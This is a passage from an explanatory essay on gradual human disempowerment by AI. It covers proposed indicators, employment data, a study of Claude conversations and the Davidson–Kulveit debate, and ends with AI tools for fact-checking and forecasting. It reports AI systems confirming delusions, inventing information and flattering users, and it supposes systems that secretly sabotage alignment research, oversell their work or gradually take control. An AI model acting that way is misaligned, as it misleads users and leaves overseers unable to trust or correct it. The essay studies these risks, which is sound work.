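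The evidence for the model is weak too. One source Sahoo cites for the rapid loss of cognitive skills is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which, judging by its title, found no decay over time. Sahoo also tests the theory on the US federal budget, and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86 to 52 per cent of federal spending. The dollar amounts and the percentages can't both be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is less than 6 per cent of that.

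Another model, summarized by MIT's project on the future of work, also has a threshold but doesn't use Sahoo's equation. In it, people renew a shared stock of knowledge by adding to it as they learn. Very accurate AI gives them less reason to learn, and the stock can pass a tipping point. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off. In this model, the outcome depends on whether people keep learning, which researchers could measure.

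### Use, dependence and lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the systems they worry about.

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI; how much AI spends without supervision; how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people |
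| Culture | The share of popular content made mainly by people; the number and depth of relationships between people and AI; changes in how culture spreads; AI's ability to move people, persuade them or invent ideologies |
| Politics | The complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them; AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

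They would also track AI's part in activities such as lobbying, through which power in one system becomes power in another.

Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI, which is different from depending on it or losing influence to it. A hospital that uses AI to read every scan doesn't depend on it if it keeps enough radiologists to do the work themselves. If it dismisses the radiologists, it becomes dependent, but its directors may still be able to change suppliers or hire new staff. They have lost influence if they object to how the AI treats patients and can't change it. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people in a whole society could still take back what they have delegated, and the same test works for a hospital.

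A single figure is rarely enough to tell these cases apart. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. If the hospital's doctors override 1 per cent of recommendations, the AI may be very good, or the doctors may be too busy to check or afraid of being blamed for disagreeing. The hospital could learn more by asking doctors to judge a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer. It could then check whether the doctor's judgement prevailed when it differed from the AI's.

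### Adoption and jobs

The available economic figures mostly measure AI use. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. A firm counts as a user whether AI drafts its emails or chooses its suppliers, so the rise doesn't show how much authority firms have given up to AI.

Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, according to data Kulveit and colleagues cited in January 2025. A lasting fall in that share would be a better warning than a fall in wages, because in the example economy above, workers' share drops from 90 to 62 per cent while wages are still rising. But the share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions or less competition between firms.

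AI's effects on employment so far seem to be concentrated among young people. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated "Canaries", their Stanford study of these effects, and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They also reported "no widespread displacement" in the update's title. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. Its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems were much weaker, so it is weak evidence about the effects of newer ones.

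A drop in employment among young workers could make firms more dependent on AI later, even if total employment holds up. Junior lawyers and programmers become the senior staff who can check AI's work, and a firm that hires none this year will have fewer experienced people in ten years. If employers are hiring fewer juniors because of what they expect AI to do, this would fit the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The employment figures alone can't show whether that is the reason, or whether young people are finding other work in which they learn just as much.

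### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct study of how AI affects people's judgement. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Suppose someone wants to protect a local forest. An AI might persuade them that the forest is only scrubland, talk them out of caring about it, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values.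 Under this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. Claude models screened the conversations and rated this potential in the relevant ones from none to severe, using a tool that kept the text private. A severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have a severe potential for distorted beliefs.

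About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. In some severe cases, the AI wrote complete romantic messages for users over dozens of exchanges, and the users apparently sent them with few changes. In others, it told users that minor coincidences proved that people were spying on them.

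Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, and some who had sent a message the AI drafted said it "wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following the AI's advice never return to say so.

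Some of the conversations show signs of dependence. Users asked the AI whether to shower or eat first, worried about reaching message limits, or said they couldn't make decisions alone. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people who appeared to have no other working source of support. The study can't show whether AI weakened that support or whether people turned to AI because they had already lost it.

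The estimates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. They cover one company's product for one week, and the researchers couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating one level off could call a moderate case severe. Severe cases are so rare that if the AI wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, false alarms would outnumber the severe cases of distorted belief that the study reported.

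They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. The increase followed the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as models made fewer ordinary mistakes, complaints about them would have made up less of the sample.

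None of this measures influence over an economy or a state. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI may outcompete those working without it, and that if the AI distorts its users' judgement, more of the world's important work could stop reflecting what people value. Their study doesn't test this, because it covers personal conversations rather than decisions by firms or governments.

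The study does show why users' approval is a poor safeguard. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their ratings were better than average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, but much worse when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted. Ratings can therefore alert a developer to harm that users recognize, but not to false beliefs they still hold.

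## Would aligned AI prevent gradual disempowerment?

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which an AI served its user badly. Kulveit and colleagues claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if every system did exactly what it was told, so better-behaved AI wouldn't resolve their concern. David Duvenaud, a co-author, defended this claim in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Tom Davidson disputes it in his post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. Kulveit and others replied in the comments.

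### Davidson's case

Davidson first objects that the machines' owners would receive the income that workers lose. In an economy with an output of 100, workers might get 60 and owners 40. If machines replaced the workers and received no pay, the owners would get all 100. Far fewer people would receive the income, but all of it would still go to humans.

Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson expects competition among easily copied systems to push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax that pay at more than 50 per cent. He sees no competitive reason for AI to own property, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profit.

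He also expects that people with money would limit harmful culture, because those who fell for destructive ideas would visibly do badly and others would copy the people who flourished.

Davidson's argument about the state concerns the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, these leaders could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers where events were heading, much as Christiano and Shulman had argued against Critch. The leaders are few and deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. At worst, he suggests, they could sit in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won.

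Davidson grants that everyone could lose power even if AI is aligned, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The guess comes from notes that he wrote in a couple of days and calls very rough. One of the paper's defenders objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the others. The defender added that if gradual disempowerment does depend on misalignment, that is a very weak condition, since today's systems aren't aligned. Davidson then qualified his wording.

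### Aligned to whom?

Kulveit replied that the debate needs a clearer definition of "aligned". By a common standard, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks AI that meets this standard could still disempower everyone. He accepts Davidson's conclusion only under a far more demanding standard, such as requiring AI to carry out what humanity as a whole would want if people were wiser and better informed.

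Kulveit assumes that institutions will align their AI to their own interests. For example, if the systems that run the US government serve it as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions over which they have no real power. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice they were losing power and change the systems' goals. He added that an AI aligned to the state should pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit doubts that the people at the top control their institutions even now. He thinks a chief executive or head of government is often closer to a servant of the organization than to its master.

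He gives the name of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as an example of a title that outlasted the power behind it. In the thirteenth century, kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has a large say in customs duties or the power to spend the money.

A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I was executed after he defied Parliament, and James II lost his throne. On this reading, the closest parallel would be AI systems taking some countries by force while others gave in to avoid the same fate, which is much more like a sudden takeover. The example also describes power passing from one group of people to another, so it shows that rulers can keep formal power after losing real power, but not that an institution can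 escape everyone's control.

Kulveit makes a stronger point about culture. Davidson expects people's tastes to limit it, but culture forms those tastes. Kulveit's example is a set of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, mostly to earn money from their posts. He says they influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Another commenter replied that people already own clickbait businesses, and the owners would compete to produce whatever attracts the most attention.

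The commenter who raised the English kings gave a reason for hope. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could end this shortage by making good writing cheap. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1 per cent of AI-made content, that content might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it.

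### Does owning capital preserve influence?

Kulveit also doubts that people could keep their influence by holding index funds, which own a small part of many companies. His argument comes from Beren's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which draws on the history of the landed aristocracy. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor players. Most of the growth was in factories, railways and other new industries, and many industrialists began with one small business and reinvested its profits. To keep pace, a landowner would have had to own part of every new venture, and even modern funds can't buy into every start-up.

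Suppose a person owns some share of the world's capital and loses 2 per cent of that share every year because of fund fees, taxes, poor advice, and new AI-run firms that their fund can't buy into. After 35 years, they have 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent, of the original share. The table shows what remains at other rates of loss.

| Yearly loss | Share left after 35 years | Share left after 100 years |
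|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 61% |
| 1% | 70% | 37% |
| 2% | 49% | 13% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.6% |

The owner might not mind losing half their share of the world's capital. If that capital grew by 10 per cent a year, it would be 28 times larger after 35 years, and the owner would be almost 14 times richer.

This result depends on the loss happening every year. A single loss of 2 per cent would leave 98 per cent permanently. Beren's argument has the same form, except that the loss comes with each round of growth. If existing owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in every round, that share halves after about 69 rounds. That takes most of a lifetime if a round lasts a year, but less than six years if it lasts a month.

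The example also describes one person, while gradual disempowerment is about humanity. Suppose each of the four causes takes half a percentage point a year. As long as people own the funds and run the state, fees and taxes go to other people, and bad advice usually enriches another investor. Only the AI-run firms could take wealth from humanity as a whole, so humanity's share would fall by 0.5 per cent a year and still be 84 per cent after 35 years. Even that decline would happen only if the firms owned themselves, since humanity as a whole loses nothing if people own the shares.

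The newcomers in Beren's Industrial Revolution example were also people. For AI systems to play the same role, someone would have to build systems that act independently and keep what they earn, and Beren sees little direct economic incentive to do so. That concession supports Davidson. But Beren also argues that owners have less control than they appear to, because managers know far more about a business than its investors do. People could therefore lose practical control of AI-run companies long before they lost their shares.

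Davidson expects people to have AI that invests for them, much as venture capitalists do for their clients. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a version of this argument in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same return, so everyone's share of wealth stays fixed, as in the top row of the table.

In practice, people don't have access to the same investments. A commenter who answered on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Trammell makes a similar point in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, comparing Americans who invest through ordinary retirement accounts with the sultan of Oman, who could invest in xAI directly. Another commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. That seems right, and it means unequal access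 mainly moves wealth from ordinary people to well-connected ones.

Kulveit's remaining worry is that property depends on a state that protects it. Davidson replied that this is already true. The commenter who had answered for Kulveit said that a worker whose savings disappear can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve, and that everyone would be in the pensioner's position if nobody earned wages.

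### Would leaders see the danger and stop?

A long critical comment on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* sets out what would have to go wrong. Its author expected the world to keep three properties:

- AI is aligned well enough that its creators can prevent outright lies and tampering with measurements.
- No powerful society gives AI strong rights, especially property rights, before people are confident that it shares human values.
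- No country finds itself in a conflict where risking humanity's destruction seems worthwhile.

The commenter wasn't sure of these three assumptions, and thought there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme. But if all three held, the commenter argued, owners, politicians and audiences could see bad results and change course. The commenter asked for a concrete story in which they don't. For example, if people were starving while the state built gold statues to please AI gods, the commenter wanted to know why no politician would win an election by promising to stop.

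One of the paper's authors largely agreed about the three properties but thought serious disempowerment could happen without any of them fully breaking down. Companies can do great harm without lying, by optimizing ruthlessly or by arranging true facts to mislead. AI could gain decision-making power in practice without having any legal rights. A chief executive who finds that every company in the industry does something harmful can't end it by closing one department. The author expected the limits on AI rights to fail first.

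This reply answers the claim that honest AI would be enough, but it doesn't explain how every shareholder, politician and official would lose out, which is the story the critic wanted. The critic noted that shareholders today know little about what their companies do and still get most of the benefits, so there must be some further cause for them all to lose out.

Truthful advice might not help if leaders ignored it. The researcher Steve Byrnes has proposed a "law of conservation of wisdom", under which an AI that follows people's preferences won't make them wiser than they want to be. Hugo Chávez, for instance, could have asked the world's best economists whether price controls would hurt Venezuela, but he imposed them anyway. Davidson found such cases useful, and thought AI advisers would be more likely to warn people about a future in which everyone died than about one that was merely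 much worse than it could have been.

Leaders who understood the danger might still fail to agree. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one coauthor confirmed the group's view that people could fail to solve such collective action problems even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative. One obstacle is that there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. Some leaders might also accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a century and then lets their AI do as it pleases. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the rest.

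Another exchange under the paper reduced the disagreement to two competing teams of people and AI. Both teams tell their AI to gain as much power as possible, but only team B insists that its people stay in charge. A defender of the paper predicted that team A would survive, with no people in power.

A critic replied that if alignment is solved, team B's AI can compete in exactly the same way. It only has to keep its people alive, which takes few resources, and let them decide later how to use the winnings. If one side must win everything, B has nearly a 50 per cent chance of being that side.

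The critic then supposed that alignment isn't solved and that B spends a month working on it. If B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, it has a one-in-three chance of starting more than a month ahead, which it now needs to finish first. If the month's work succeeds half the time, B has a one-in-six chance of winning with its people in charge, a third of its original chance.

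The critic regards this as an ordinary failure of alignment, and says the two sides differ on whether keeping humans in control sets team B back once or in every round of competition. Team B keeps most of its power after a single setback, but repeated setbacks shrink its power like the share of capital in the table. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about which is more likely.

### When a few people stay in control

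Much of the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe still holds despite Davidson's objections if it applies to most people instead of everyone. In this version, rulers and company owners keep their power while citizens lose theirs. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named it the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of oil states.

Davidson takes this danger seriously but distinguishes it from an AI-enabled coup, in which people deliberately seize power by illegitimate means. Under the intelligence curse, an elite can end up in control by letting markets and politics take their course. He considers coups more worrying because they would concentrate power further.

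This need not lead to poverty. In the earlier essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine imagines that American billionaires give 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, to roughly 70,000 times its present level, before that 1 per cent could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If wealth doubled every six months, this would take eight years. But the recipients would depend on the generosity of people who didn't need them. Trammell argues that, unless the rich become unprecedentedly generous, a steeply progressive global tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality in a stable, fully automated world.

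Davidson suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, so that people have their own income and depend less on yearly redistribution. The law would require them to invest the capital and spend no more than the interest.

This would protect their income better than their influence. Someone who spent all the interest would keep the same amount of capital while the economy grew. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year, that person's share would fall to less than 4 per cent of its original size in 35 years, even without fees or bad advice.

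### The threat at its strongest

Davidson also tries to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for customers. The AI systems don't seek power over the world, but they have preferences of their own and serve people imperfectly. Anyone who wants to compete must use them.

People then adopt beliefs that make this feel acceptable. Some decide that if an AI wants to make paperclips, nobody has the right to object. Others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away, or embrace "successionism", the view that AI ought to replace humanity. Companies sell flattering systems because customers prefer them, and drop truthful ones that make the company look bad. People who want the truth distrust AI, so they start fewer AI companies and lose ground to people who trust it more.

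In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that give their owner a tiny benefit and divert more than 99 per cent of the resources to their own ends. Leaders have little selfish reason to stop this, because they expect to live well.

Governments also struggle to make binding agreements. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of the other country's AI to confirm that the other AI will keep a promise. The other country would refuse, because nobody has yet verified the inspecting AI and it might pass secrets home.

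Davidson found this story coherent but doubted that culture would change so much. He argued that large cultural changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. A commenter replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, and that spending time among vast numbers of AI systems could change a culture the way mass immigration does.

He then asked whether the story would still work without the misalignment. Companies might know how to build truthful AI and choose not to, and might even deceive themselves about it. A minority who valued the truth could use aligned systems to preserve their wealth, but they might own less than 1 per cent of the total and lose any vote about the future.

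This version persuaded him more than he had expected, but he still thought it unlikely to be a major threat. Systems have to be truthful wherever customers can check them, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. AI companies' employees would also have good reasons to want truthful models for themselves.

### Could AI stay slightly misaligned?

The version with misalignment requires AI to remain for years too well aligned to seize power but not aligned enough to protect people's interests. Davidson thinks this state may be unstable, because people would set AI to work on the problem. He imagines millions of superintelligent systems that think more than 100 times as fast as people. At 100 times human speed, a million of them would do the equivalent of 300 million years of human thinking in three years.

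Davidson expects one of two results. Either AI systems are aligned well enough to make some progress on alignment research, which produces better-aligned systems that make more progress, or the research stalls. If it stalls because the systems secretly sabotage it, the threat is power-seeking AI after all. If it stalls because they don't care about the research and don't hide it, he thinks people would probably notice.

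The argument assumes that someone can tell good alignment research from bad. A system that optimizes for high ratings could produce impressive papers without making AI any safer, just as the auditors in Christiano's 2021 story produced good reports. Davidson acknowledges that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex, so even an enormous research effort might never catch up.

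One defender of the paper raised a different problem. Even if alignment can be solved, aligned systems might perform so much worse than others that competition would discourage companies from using them. Redwood Research described systems that oversell their work, which suggests that AI in 2026 was somewhere between aligned and misaligned, but those systems were far weaker than the ones Davidson has in mind.

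### Would handing over control be bad?

Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions, since they are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI that shared their aims could pursue those aims better. He compares human control in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make important choices. He thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake if there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. People who delegated might even gain control as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define it, because they would achieve more of their goals.

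His argument depends on that evidence. In the discussion he accepted that handing control to sufficiently misaligned AI would be disastrous, and that people should perhaps demand better alignment before a handover than is needed just to prevent AI from seizing power.

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Matthew Barnett describes a peaceful transition to a world in which people and AI share power and both benefit. His argument doesn't require AI to share human goals. In a comment on the forum version of Beren's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he compared AI agents to children, who deserve some control over the future when they grow up. He thinks a mind matters morally if it is sentient, whether or not it is biological. If some AI systems have experiences that matter, a future that serves only people could neglect most of those who live in it.

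Other commenters asked what people could offer AI that did everything better than they did. Barnett answered that people could trade their land, businesses and investments, much as retired people live off their property today. He expects the law to protect them, and argues that any single person is already helpless against the rest of society, yet most people don't live in fear of it.

One critic replied that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have passed a law to keep people out of their habitats. The critic also expected AI to invest better than people and eventually own everything. The speed would depend on how much better it invested. If AI systems began with 1 per cent of all capital and their holdings grew by 2 per cent a year relative to people's, they would own half after about 230 years, or after about 25 years if the rate were 20 per cent.

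Barnett's comparison with the law is weakest here. A legal system protects weak individuals partly because the people who enforce it could one day need the same protection. AI systems that never expected to be in a human's position would need some other reason to uphold human property rights, such as caring about people or relying on the same courts to settle their own disputes. AI systems that cared about people would already be partly aligned, while reliance on the courts would keep people safe only as long as AI systems found it useful to have one set of laws for everyone.

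## Using AI to protect society's shared understanding

Davidson's answer to gradual disempowerment relies on AI that tells people truthfully where events are heading. Developers may not produce such AI by default, because persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true. Christiano credits this contrast to Wei Dai in *What failure looks like*. A developer can measure whether an AI helped someone find the truth only by already knowing the answer, and people most need help with questions nobody has settled.

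In every gradual story, people lose track of events, which helps explain why they waste the years they have to respond. In Critch's story, board members can't tell whether their companies serve humanity, and in Kasirzadeh's, people in 2040 struggle to agree that there is an emergency. Some researchers therefore want to use AI to improve collective epistemics, meaning the ways a society finds out what is true, argues about it and reaches shared conclusions.

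Lukas Finnveden gives a rough idea of the possible benefit in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks most of the danger comes from "unforced errors", because hardly any powerful people want AI to take over. If people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve. This is one person's judgement, and it fits some stories better than others, since firms in a race can understand the danger and still fail to agree on stopping.

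Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people should build helpful tools early instead of waiting for the market to supply them. If a tool that detects a new kind of AI fraud would normally arrive six months after the fraud, speeding it up by seven months would make it ready first. A small group can do this on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous tool may need wide agreement. The Future of Life Foundation acted on similar reasoning in 2025 with its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks on prototypes. Several of the projects have continued, according to a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter.

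### Checking claims

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed holding AI to a stricter standard than people, because an AI system that talks to millions of people can tell each of them a different lie. They call a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it says only what is true. They prefer to require truthfulness, because an examiner can check a statement against the facts without working out what the system believes.

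An honesty rule would also allow an AI to mislead people by saying false things it believes. Suppose a drug company rewards its sales assistant for sales, and the assistant sells more when it calls a harmful drug harmless. If the company also penalizes it for saying things it doesn't believe, training might produce an assistant that sincerely believes the drug is harmless, and so passes honesty tests while still misleading customers.

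No system can always be right, so Evans and colleagues would forbid only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. If ordinary AI could find the drug's side effects in published trials, the assistant's claim would break the rule, even without proof that it had hurt a customer or was meant to deceive. The standard would rise as AI improved. Certification bodies would test whether whole systems were reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that were challenged.

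A system could still mislead people with true statements. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests a "pedantic mode" to make this harder. A checker would list every claim a careful reader might take from an answer and compare each one with sources. This would catch an answer that implies something false, though one that presents only the facts favoring one side might still pass.

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a working system for checking claims. Users write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate them. The software shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, it models each rating as

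rating = a + g + h + v × s.

Here, a is the average rating on the site, g is how generously the reader rates notes, v is the reader's viewpoint, which the software infers from past ratings, and s is the note's slant. The remaining term, h, is the helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain, and a note needs a high h to appear.

For example, suppose 900 readers lean one way and 100 the other. One note seems helpful to 80 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller, while another seems helpful to 65 per cent of each. The partisan note would win a simple vote, by 74 per cent to 65, but the other note would win by 65 per cent to 50 if the two groups were given equal weight.

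*Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes alongside people while only people rated them. By December 2025 the first AI-written notes approved this way had appeared on X, and Forethought considered it proven that bots could write notes people find helpful, at least for some posts. The main advantage of AI-written notes is speed, since a correction does little good after a false story has spread. But a "helpful" rating from both sides is only a proxy for accuracy. Both sides can share a mistake, and a model that learned to maximize their approval might write notes that merely sound fair.

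Forethought would like similar notes to appear anywhere on the internet. AI would also predict which notes readers would approve, so the software could show those notes before enough people had rated them. Real ratings would then correct the predictions. Forethought guesses that covering a post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

Forethought also imagines software that highlights manipulative wording and misleading citations as someone reads, though this personal checking would cost more. Someone might read 30 pages of 20 sentences each in an hour. If the software made five requests to a model per sentence, and each used 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), checking those pages would take 3 million tokens and cost from $1 to hundreds of dollars at 2025 prices. Such checking therefore makes most sense for widely read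 texts, where one check serves everyone, or for important documents such as a bill before parliament.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known trial of using AI to correct people's beliefs. The participants were 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, a kind of belief that many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo that lasted about eight minutes. The researchers had told the model to argue against the theory by answering that person's evidence. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

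In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. About 27 per cent of those who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the controls. The effect was still there two months later, and would have been 12.7 points even if the 14 per cent who skipped the follow-up had all returned to their old beliefs. Belief fell by 12.3 points in a second experiment with slightly different questions, and by 11 in a third with less attentive participants. People who considered their theory extremely important to their view of the world changed less, by about 6 points.

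A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and 0.8 per cent misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so the trial no longer shows what current AI can do. But it is still good evidence that people will change a firmly held belief when someone patiently answers their particular reasons for it.

### Forecasting

Forecasting makes the difference between helping and persuading measurable, because events eventually settle the question. One common measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has an 80 per cent chance. A forecaster who says 80 per cent expects a score of

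0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16.

A forecaster who exaggerates and says 99 per cent can expect a score of about 0.196. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they really think, and training an AI on this score rewards it for doing the same.

Finnveden describes how developers could train AI systems to forecast events over different time ranges. For the next day's events, some AI systems could write thousands of questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others could answer them, and others could read the paper and mark the answers. Events 1 to 12 months away would provide too few results to train on in this way, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work. For later events, developers would have to rely on people to judge the reasoning, guided by what had worked for events 1 to 12 months away.

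He also suggests training models only on old text, so that researchers could ask them about later events whose outcomes are already known. This is difficult because a website may have updated an article after its publication date, and a single added sentence can reveal the outcome. One research team avoided this problem by letting its system read only a few sites with reliable dates.

Early results were promising. *LLM Ensemble Prediction Capabilities Rival Human Crowd Accuracy* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the combined forecasts and those of a crowd of 925 people. But 31 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the models are long out of date. The forecasting site Metaculus was already running bot-only contests in 2024. These contests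 are a better test because developers must submit forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

Forecasting is least useful for the most important questions in the gradual stories, because their answers are decades away. For example, developers can't wait 30 years to learn whether an automated economy still serves people and then train a model on the answer. Short-range forecasts could still help by predicting things that people can check sooner, such as whether wages in an industry will fall next year or whether a regulator will be able to reverse an automated decision.

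### Mediating disagreement

People may also need help finding what they agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a language model to mediate in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. The model drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best overall support. Members then criticized that statement, and the model revised it.

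In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the discussion. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results. The AI's statements also took account of minority criticism instead of just repeating the majority view.

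This trial, also from before 2025, measured agreement, not accuracy. A group that is wrong about the effects of a tax can agree on a well-written statement that repeats the error. Mediation would help more in a situation like Critch's race, where firms or states already see the danger but can't find terms they all accept. Forethought imagines AI negotiators that examine each side's secrets in confidence and search a huge number of possible deals. AI inspectors might also verify compliance with a treaty without revealing anything else they saw.

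Such tools could also do harm. A small group that coordinated better than everyone else could use them to take power. Forethought also warns that if AI made it easier to commit to a threat, people might race to make threats first. It adds that binding agreements might fix important choices before anyone was wise enough to make them. Both sides would need to trust AI inspectors, and the governments in Davidson's scenario couldn't establish that trust.

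### Tracing sources

People learn most of what they know second-hand. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* gives the example of the climate in Hawaii, which most people can't observe but may want to know about. If every document carried a record of where it came from and who wrote it, readers could trace a claim to its origin and check how reliable its author had been.

In Forethought's version, AI would split documents into individual claims, follow the citations for each and score every link in the chain. It would also look for circular citations, where two articles rely on each other. A reader who tapped on a statistic in a news story might learn that 40 articles repeat it and that all of them depend on one survey of 200 people. Errors can build up, though. If the AI interprets each link correctly 95 per cent of the time, it gets a ten-link chain entirely right only about 60 per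 cent of the time.

A related tool would track people instead of claims. It would collect a public figure's past statements, check whether their predictions came true and whether they kept their promises, and publish a rating of their reliability on each subject. Pundits could protect their scores by deleting old mistakes or saying only obvious things, so the tool would also have to record who deletes posts and who makes interesting predictions. Forethought estimates this would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person.

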